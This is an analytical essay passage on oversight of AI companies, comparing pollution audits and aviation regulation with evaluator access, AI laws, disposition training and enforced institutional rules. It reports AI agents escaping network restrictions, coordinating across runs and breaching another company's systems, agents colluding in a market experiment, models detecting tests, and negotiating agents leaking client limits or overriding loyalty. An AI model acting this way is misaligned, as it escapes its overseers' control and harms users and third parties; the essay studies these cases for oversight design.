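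| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | Unannounced visits for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
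| Dust readings just below the limit when re-checked | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants did the re-checks, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the study, they also re-checked some plants in the existing system without warning the auditors. Auditors in that system reported 7% of dust readings above the limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it.

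Across all pollutants, auditors in the existing system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than re-checks found it. The new system cut that gap to about five points. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement cannot be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction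 shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants were the most likely to be punished if their true pollution was reported. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

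A simplified example shows why audits must be both honest and backed by penalties to deter pollution. Suppose cleaning up would cost a very dirty plant $5,000 a year, and a truthful report would bring a $20,000 penalty. If auditors hide the problem four times out of five, the plant expects to pay $4,000 in penalties and keeps polluting. If they hide it only once in five, the plant expects to pay $16,000 and cleans up. Honest auditing would not change what a plant slightly over the limit does, because that plant would get only a warning letter.

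The researchers made all the changes at once, so they could not be sure which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the re-checkers might begin colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. India adopted national rules in August 2025, which also assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies with which they have financial, professional or family ties. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a government officer's findings will override the auditor's if the two disagree.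 An honest officer could therefore correct a bribed auditor's findings, but a bribed officer could also overrule an honest auditor. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi research group, complains that the public can rarely see audit results. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

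### Conditions for effective oversight

Independent pay is the condition with the best experimental support, but independence depends on more than the source of the money. The FAA does not rely on Boeing for its budget, but the people who did much of its checking relied on Boeing for their careers. A regulator can also be too close to an industry that its government wants to promote. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" in Japanese nuclear governance, in which serious problems persisted even though formal procedures had been followed.

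Overseers also need access to facts that the company has not selected for them. The FAA was entitled to know about the stronger MCAS, but that was of little use to staff who didn't know to ask about it. Rules can help by requiring companies to keep records that an outsider can follow. Kierans and colleagues describe a standard for aviation software that requires documentation throughout its development, so that regulators can audit it. Surprise visits help when a company could otherwise tidy up before the inspector arrives or, as at KPMG, learn which files the inspector will open.

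Independent technical experts are harder to find, because the people who understand a new aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to lend experts to an investigation. It excludes lawyers and insurers, and its own staff lead the work and write the report. A manufacturer still has some influence over how investigators understand its product, so the arrangement is safe only if the board has enough experts of its own to notice a misleading answer.

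Finally, somebody must be both able and willing to stop the activity. The FAA had the legal power to ground the MAX after the first crash but did not use it for more than four months. But when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024, the agency grounded similar aircraft the next day and within three weeks barred Boeing from expanding MAX production.

A single agency would have trouble both punishing mistakes and learning from them, because the threat of punishment discourages people from admitting them. American aviation therefore divides the work: NASA collects reports of mistakes, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA can ground aircraft. This arrangement fails when the FAA ignores the NTSB, as it did over the DC-10's cargo door. Since 1974, federal law has required the Secretary of Transportation to respond to NTSB recommendations in writing within 90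 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them, so the public can at least learn of a refusal before another accident.

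## Outside oversight of AI companies

The United States has no AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided which outsiders could come in to investigate and how long they could stay.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises an account by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and hacking tests got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built another within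 days of the tests restarting. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Three outside researchers then went to OpenAI to examine the breach. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. Their August report found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test scored them. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

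Three people could not read all 70,000 items. At 20 seconds each, that would take one person about 49 eight-hour days, and the three had at most 18 working days on site between them. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the AI agents' output often left out key details or was wrong. The finding about why the agents attacked is therefore less certain than if people had read the records themselves.

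The NTSB has a legal right to an airline's records, but these researchers depended on an invitation and on employees willing to help them. OpenAI later fired three safety employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One was Tomek Korbak, the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. Whatever the reason, his firing may make his former colleagues more guarded with the next outside team.

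Government investigators can compel AI companies to hand over information that METR could only request. The FTC began a probe of AI companies in the summer, and in October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News confirmed the subpoenas with the agency in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives, and that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

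Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and held a hearing on the 30th. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several senators agreed with Painter, but the hearing ended without a decision on next steps.

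None of these bodies does the NTSB's job. The FTC and the states look for violations. The METR team mainly wanted to know what had happened, but it could not compel anyone to provide information.

The breach also shows that outsiders need to examine models early in development. Evaluators used to work mainly on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught this breach, which arose much earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, hopes to do the earlier testing itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the dates support the conclusion, since the first warning signs appeared in May, during internal work on models.

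### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators work under tighter terms; SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons,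 needs the company's approval to publish.

METR published its first results three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company with full control over the review might well have removed the second judgment.

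The redactions are a bigger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and give its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

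OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

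Under another condition quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

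Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The agreement also prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a serious omission because the Hugging Face breach arose from internal training and testing. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public.

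OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and on-site equipment, so it avoids one of the pressures an ordinary auditor faces. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access. The Gujarat experiment changed both who paid the auditor and who chose it, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, looks least like an auditor. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

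Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the comparison leaves out most of what makes bank supervision work. A bank does not decide whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but they all belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

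Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. A contract would then let a named outsider halt certain actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size. Companies could sign this contract without waiting for legislation. But even strong powers are useless if the supervisor hesitates to use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

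### What the laws require

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can order the provider to withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to the same maximum as for a breach of Article 50.

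The AI Act's strictest duties for these models, such as assessing dangers and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models with "systemic risk". As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second would pass that number in about 12 days. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so the Commission has much less power over a model that an American company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was when its agents broke out.

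New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to a new state office within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so the deadline would not have helped between May and July, when OpenAI's engineers had seen the traffic but not understood it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

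Illinois SB 315 will require audits of large developers from 2028, so the public will no longer have to trust a company's published safety plan without an outside check. Developers will probably hire and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits. If so, the auditors will face the same pressure that led auditors in Gujarat to report false pollution readings.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed in 2026, deal with the supply of auditors. SB 813 concerns private organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns a state register of AI auditors. These laws could make it easier to tell competent auditors from unqualified ones. But an auditor who can only withhold approval cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

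The White House accord of 29 September addresses similar issues but is not legally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the next day's hearing that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

The accord may still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues point out that American judges can hold a company to reasonable practice even when its whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not having a working radio, although most tugs had none. A company that signed the accord and then skipped the outside audit would have trouble arguing that nobody could reasonably have expected one.

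| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | Skill | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A public body | Can demand documents and test models | Own staff and experts it appoints | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office | Safety plans and incident reports | The office is new | Penalties after a violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the developer | Audits from 2028 | Depends on who becomes an auditor | None for the auditor |
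| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Probably the audited company | Depends on the audit | The laws' main concern | None for the auditor |
| White House accord | The company | What the company agrees to | No common standard | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; evaluators should not depend on it financially | Close to an employee's, with exceptions | Experienced, but only six people | None |
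| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI chooses; Transluce takes no fee | Narrower, and different for each | Specialists in different problems | None |

Only the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, and it gained that power four months ago. In the United States, the people with the best access to AI companies have no authority over them.

### When companies stop themselves

A company can stop its own work faster than any regulator could order it to. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. On 20 September, an agent in training got past network restrictions again. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised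 scope in internal tests.

Those decisions were probably expensive, and they are evidence that AI companies sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example, since OpenAI acted on its own test results before customers had the model. But the August pause came after the agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI alone decides when it is safe to resume.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent is supposed to check such decisions. When the company restructured in 2025, state attorneys general obtained commitments that left the nonprofit in control of safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight. If the coalition is right, the committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings may do little with them.

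A company can change a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did. Its safety policy used to commit it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it replaced that pledge with a conditional one, under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its position without making anyone safer. But the new pledge doesn't require a pause when competitors are close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

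Disclosure has worked better than promises in at least one case. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic might have found them much later if OpenAI had not reported the breach. NASA's reporting system makes this kind of learning routine in aviation, and Painter asked the Senate to encourage it.

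### Objections to stronger oversight

Stronger oversight could end up serving the companies. Hawley complained at the September hearing that AI executives ask for regulation but want to write it themselves and want an exemption from antitrust law (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Evaluators could benefit too. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, asked senators at the same hearing to consider requiring embedded evaluation, which would create work for organisations like his. Government agencies can also have competing interests. The FTC's chairman sits on a White House task force that Engadget considers more interested in promoting American AI than in regulating it.

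When AI companies choose their own evaluators, there is a high risk of capture, meaning that the evaluators serve the companies' interests instead of the public's. Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to companies at random would reduce this risk, as would publishing every case in which a company refuses an evaluator access. These measures would not help much if Congress let the companies write the audit standard.

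Oversight could also be a heavy burden for small firms. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 20% for one with $10 million, so a flat requirement would favour the largest developers. Legislators can exempt small companies, as New York does, but a small company could still build a dangerous model as training gets cheaper. The EU's threshold is based on computing power, so it would cover a small company that trained a very large model. Neither approach deals well with open-weight models because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

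President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he considers it vital to national interests, and Amodei accepts that the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Inspection doesn't require a slowdown, since METR's six people can read documents at Anthropic while training continues. The objection to slowing down applies more strongly to a power to order a halt, because a company could lose its lead if it stopped for several months.

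Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told the Senate that requiring American developers to spend less on improving their models could slow China's progress as well. This could be true if Chinese developers build on American advances, but it is hard to test. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a more hopeful precedent, the 1987 agreement that let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites. Training runs may be harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because a training run may look much like any other use of a data centre.

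The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest objection to answer quickly. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit a frontier AI company when large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so Anthropic and OpenAI already draw on the same small pool of experts.

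Illinois has left some time to train more auditors before 2028, and steady funding would help evaluators hire people whom AI companies would otherwise recruit. AI tools can do some of the reading, although the Hugging Face investigators found theirs unreliable. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how long each new model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A widening gap between the two times would be a sign that reviewers were falling behind, though neither figure would prove that a model was safe.

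## Training a model's dispositions compared with binding its maker

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic can read documents and run tests, but neither they nor Anthropic can watch everything that every copy of a model does. When nobody is checking, a model's behavior depends largely on how its developer trained it. Supporters of disposition training see this as its main advantage over law, while critics doubt that anyone can tell whether the training worked.

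### How developers train dispositions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books and web pages. Nobody has made that collection conform to any set of values, as Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), so at this stage a model may continue a fraudster's e-mail as readily as a recipe.

The developer then writes down how the model should behave, in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model specification. The usual aims are for the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims can conflict, for example when a user wants help with something dangerous.

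The next step is to train the model on examples of good answers. In Constitutional AI, the model helps to write them. Suppose a user asks for a fake invoice and the model produces one. The developer has the model criticise its answer against a written principle and then revise it. The revised answer declines because the invoice would help with fraud. After many such corrections, the developer trains the model on the revised answers.

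The next stage is training on feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and another model judges which better fits a randomly chosen principle. If the judge puts a 90% probability on the refusal and 10% on the fake invoice, the developer uses those figures to help train a scoring system. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In an older version of this method, people judge the answers. Some newer models also consult the written principles before they answer.

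Developers and outside evaluators then test the model in situations where misconduct would give it an advantage, such as a simulated job in which following a rule means missing a target. They can also inspect the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For instance, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that accompanies deception. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that probes could detect almost perfectly when certain models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the misbehaviour themselves, and deception that arises by accident may look different inside the model.

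### What the training has achieved

Early language models often produced abusive or dangerous text, and current ones usually refuse to. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, criticises training on feedback but accepts that this training made erratic text generators helpful, honest and harmless in most interactions.

Training can also reduce hidden misconduct. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research taught a model to reason about written rules against deception, and its rate of covert misconduct in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which may account for part of the fall.

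A developer that rewards good conduct only in tests cannot easily tell whether the model has learned to behave well in general or only in tests. An older experiment with a simple video game shows why. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles, ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward.

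The results from 2026 are mixed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists persistent faults, including flattery, leaks of private information and an ability to recognise safety tests. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and the four incidents Anthropic found in its own test records also count against the training.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) uses the attack to argue that aligning individual models is not enough, because the agents developed shared aims that nobody had assigned to them. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the system's refusals for the test, which weakens the incident as evidence against training dispositions. But it does show that a trained disposition protects outsiders only while the developer leaves it in place.

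### The argument for institutions

*Institutional AI*, by Pierucci and colleagues, gives three reasons not to rely on dispositions. A model may acquire goals its developer did not intend, as the agent in the video game did. A capable model may then treat its written principles as non-binding when they conflict with those goals, and behave well only when it expects to be checked. Agents that each behave well alone may also do harm together, for example by keeping prices high. The paper calls internal signs of alignment "cheap to fake and impossible to verify" because a model with good goals looks the same from the outside as one that is pretending.

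They would therefore put the safeguard outside the model. Each of their rules states what an agent must not do and what will happen if it does. One program watches the agents' public actions, another imposes the penalty, and a permanent log lets people check both. This also gives an inspector less to examine. A group of 1,200 agents contains about 719,000 pairs that might behave badly together, but the rules need checking only once, however many agents they cover.

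"Impossible to verify" is too strong, given the results with probes, although nobody has shown that probes work on a capable model that is trying to fool them. The saving in inspection may also be smaller than it sounds, because someone still has to make sure the monitoring program detects harmful cooperation, and its designers may not know in advance what to look for.

### An experiment with competing agents

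The same research group tested its idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two AI agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products. In each round, they decided how much of each product to make, and each product's price fell as its total output rose. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The agents had instructions to maximise profit and could see the market's history, but could not talk to each other.

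Each firm is tempted to take one product and leave the other to its rival. The experiment replicates an earlier study in which each product sold for 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is total output, and cost one firm 40 and the other 50 to make. If we read those figures as dollars, firms that competed would each earn about $1,444 a round at a price of about $63. If they divided the market and acted as monopolists, each would earn $1,800 at a price of $70.

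A penalty removes the temptation if *pS* is at least as large as the extra profit, which is $356 here, where *p* is the chance of detection and *S* is the penalty's cost. The lightest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or $630 for a firm earning $1,800, so it would deter the firm if the chance of detection was above about 56%. The heaviest fine took the whole $1,800 and would deter the firm if the chance was above about 20%.

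The researchers compared three arrangements. Some agents had no rules about collusion. Others had instructions that banned it but set no penalty. A program monitored the rest for signs of a divided market and responded with a warning, then fines, then a suspension. These agents got a notice of their status every round and could earn credits for returning to competition. The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against copies of themselves and one another.

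| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban barely changed collusion on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, but the threat alone was not enough. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

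The experiment shows that telling a model about a rule is a poor substitute for enforcing it. It does not show that institutions work better than disposition training, because the written ban was only a paragraph in the instructions, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not train any model to avoid collusion.

The improvement is also hard to interpret. The program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the collusion score is built from the same two measures, so the agents may have learned to avoid detection. The score doesn't measure what buyers paid, either. In the earlier study, firms often ended up making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Dividing the market this way would count as severe collusion on this scale, but the firms produced so much that, with that study's numbers, the price would be $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.

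### The argument for training

In the runs with penalties, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. Four rounds of collusion do limited damage, but a penalty five steps after an agent deletes a hospital's records does not help the patients. A disposition not to delete records works before the first step and every later one, without anyone having to detect anything.

Training can also protect people who are owed no duty of loyalty, such as a neighbour whom a user asks an agent to harass. Riedl and Desai note that models often refuse such requests because of their training. The neighbour might be able to sue the user after being harassed, but would surely prefer that the agent refuse.

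Courts can hold someone liable only if they can reach them. Törnberg argues that because agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, with records of what their agents did. Someone who runs an open-weight model anonymously, or from a country that ignores foreign judgments, may never face a claim. The model's trained refusals still work on that person's computer unless the person removes them. Determined criminals with suitable hardware and some skill can remove the refusals, or obtain a model that never had the later stages of training. Training therefore protects better against careless or impulsive users than against organised crime.

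Dispositions can also cover situations that a rule's author did not foresee. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including fees, for a dozen eggs. A $50 spending limit would have allowed the purchase, and few people would think to write a separate limit for eggs. A model with a good sense of what customers want would have asked first. This agent evidently lacked that sense, so training does not always cover such cases either.

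The objection that matters most in practice is that even a low failure rate produces many failures when a model acts often enough. A model that behaves well 99.99% of the time still misbehaves 100 times in a million actions. Chai adds that as agents take more steps on their own, people can review a smaller share of what they do, so the model gets the least feedback where it has the most freedom.

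### Whether the two are substitutes

Suppose a bank's agents propose a million payments a day. With poor training, one in 100 is improper, and with good training, one in 10,000. A separate program catches 95% of improper payments. With poor training, 10,000 improper payments go out each day without the program and 500 with it. With good training, the figures are 100 and 5.

Training and outside control are partly substitutes, because the program stops 9,500 improper payments a day if the training is poor but only 95 if it is good. A bank with a well-trained model therefore has less reason to pay for the program. But if an improper payment costs $10,000 on average, the 95 that good training doesn't prevent would cost the bank $950,000 a day without the program.

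The calculation assumes that the program catches the same share of improper payments whatever the model's dispositions. That is reasonable if the model makes honest mistakes, but if it looks for payments that the program will miss, the 95% figure is far too high. Outside control is then weakest against the models that most need it, so even a company with a good monitoring program cannot safely neglect training.

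Institutions also depend on trained dispositions. A model has no money of its own to lose, and the fines in the market experiment influenced the agents only because they followed their instructions to maximise profit. An agent that cared about something else could have ignored the fines. Suspension would still have worked, because it forced a firm's production to zero whatever the agent wanted.

Training also depends on institutions, because the developer decides what to train for. A company has a motive to reward engagement if it earns more when users stay longer, and to skip tests if it is in a hurry. Liability and a duty of loyalty give it reasons to do neither. A published constitution could also help, because an outside evaluator can compare the model's conduct with the developer's stated training goals.

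Pierucci and colleagues say safety training remains crucial, and they propose combining it with their institutions. Developers would let agents interact under enforced rules, record what the agents did once enforcement made compliance advantageous, and train new models on those records. A model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn which behavior the monitor fails to detect. Developers could reduce this risk by reserving some monitors for checking the trained model.

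### Teaching models to follow the law

Some legal scholars want developers to use the law as a source of a model's dispositions. Kolt and colleagues call this legal alignment and distinguish it from regulating AI companies. A developer would design a model to comply with the legal rules that would bind a person in its place. For example, a model that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law applies to software. The developer would also design the model to interpret ambiguous instructions using lawyers' methods, and would borrow legal structures such as agency and fiduciary duty. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum, and developers would add other principles to it.

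The main attraction of binding the maker by law is legitimacy. Legislatures and courts in a democracy answer to the people whom the rules affect, while companies write constitutions for their models with little public input.

Boeglin (2026) argues in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that scholars have mostly treated law as an umpire that penalises bad conduct and neglected its use as a coach. In his example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 is there that day, and the best available room costs $1,000. An equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper.

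Under agency law, the assistant would have to consider whether it has authority to spend so much. The duty of loyalty would stop it from choosing the hotel that pays OpenAI a higher commission. Under the methods used to interpret contracts, it would look at the user's past bookings and at ordinary commercial practice. Criminal law would forbid it to blackmail the hotelier into a discount, even if the user did not mind. The assistant still would not know from these rules whether the user is going to the race, but an agent sometimes has a duty to ask its principal for clarification, and here one question would be enough to find out.

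Boeglin anticipates the objections that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and designed for human beings. Incompleteness seems the most serious for everyday use, since no ordinary law forbids an assistant from advising a lonely man to skip dinner with his sister's friends. Law designed for people is also hard to apply to a model. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, and it is unclear what would count as one in a model. Developers would also have to choose which country's law to use, and the user, the servers and the person affected may be in three different places. Kolt and colleagues leave open who should make that choice.

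Legal alignment also has the weaknesses of training. A model that has learned the law can still break it, as the agents in the market experiment broke their written ban. Clearer principles help the developer specify what behavior to train for, but the model may still not behave that way.

The usual principles leave out loyalty, among other things. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, but pays the higher price because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction and told no lies, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai would add loyalty to what developers train for, along with disclosure to third parties, so that a seller knows whom an agent is buying for.

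Training alone is unlikely to solve this problem, because the company that would have to train the agent to choose the $425 offer profits from the $450 sale. A legal duty of loyalty would give the company a reason to train the agent that way, and the training would apply the duty to purchases too small for anyone to sue over.

### How agents perform as negotiators

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether existing models act as an agent should. Its SovereignNegotiation-Bench contains 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The model represents a client who has set a worst acceptable price, a range in which the model must ask before agreeing, and some facts to keep private. In some cases, the client tightens the limit halfway through. A scripted opponent bargains, bluffs, asks for information it does not need or hides instructions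 in its messages.

Liu checked for three kinds of breach: accepting terms worse than the client's limit (loyalty), acting without the required approval (authority), and revealing secrets (confidentiality). Of the 13,755 agreements the 17 models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The share ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. A benchmark that counted only completed deals would have recorded every agreement as a success.

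The models were better at respecting the client's limit than at keeping it secret. Fifteen of the 17 models accepted terms below the limit in 6% of negotiations or fewer, but ten revealed the limit in more than 30%. In one case, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The model asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would accept $145, and it got $145.

The opponent in this test always takes advantage when a negotiator reveals its client's limit. Liu wrote a simple program that negotiated by fixed rules and captured 70% of the available gain on average. When he added one sentence disclosing the client's limit, the gain fell to zero. Real AI opponents often fail to use such information, so the loss would usually be smaller today.

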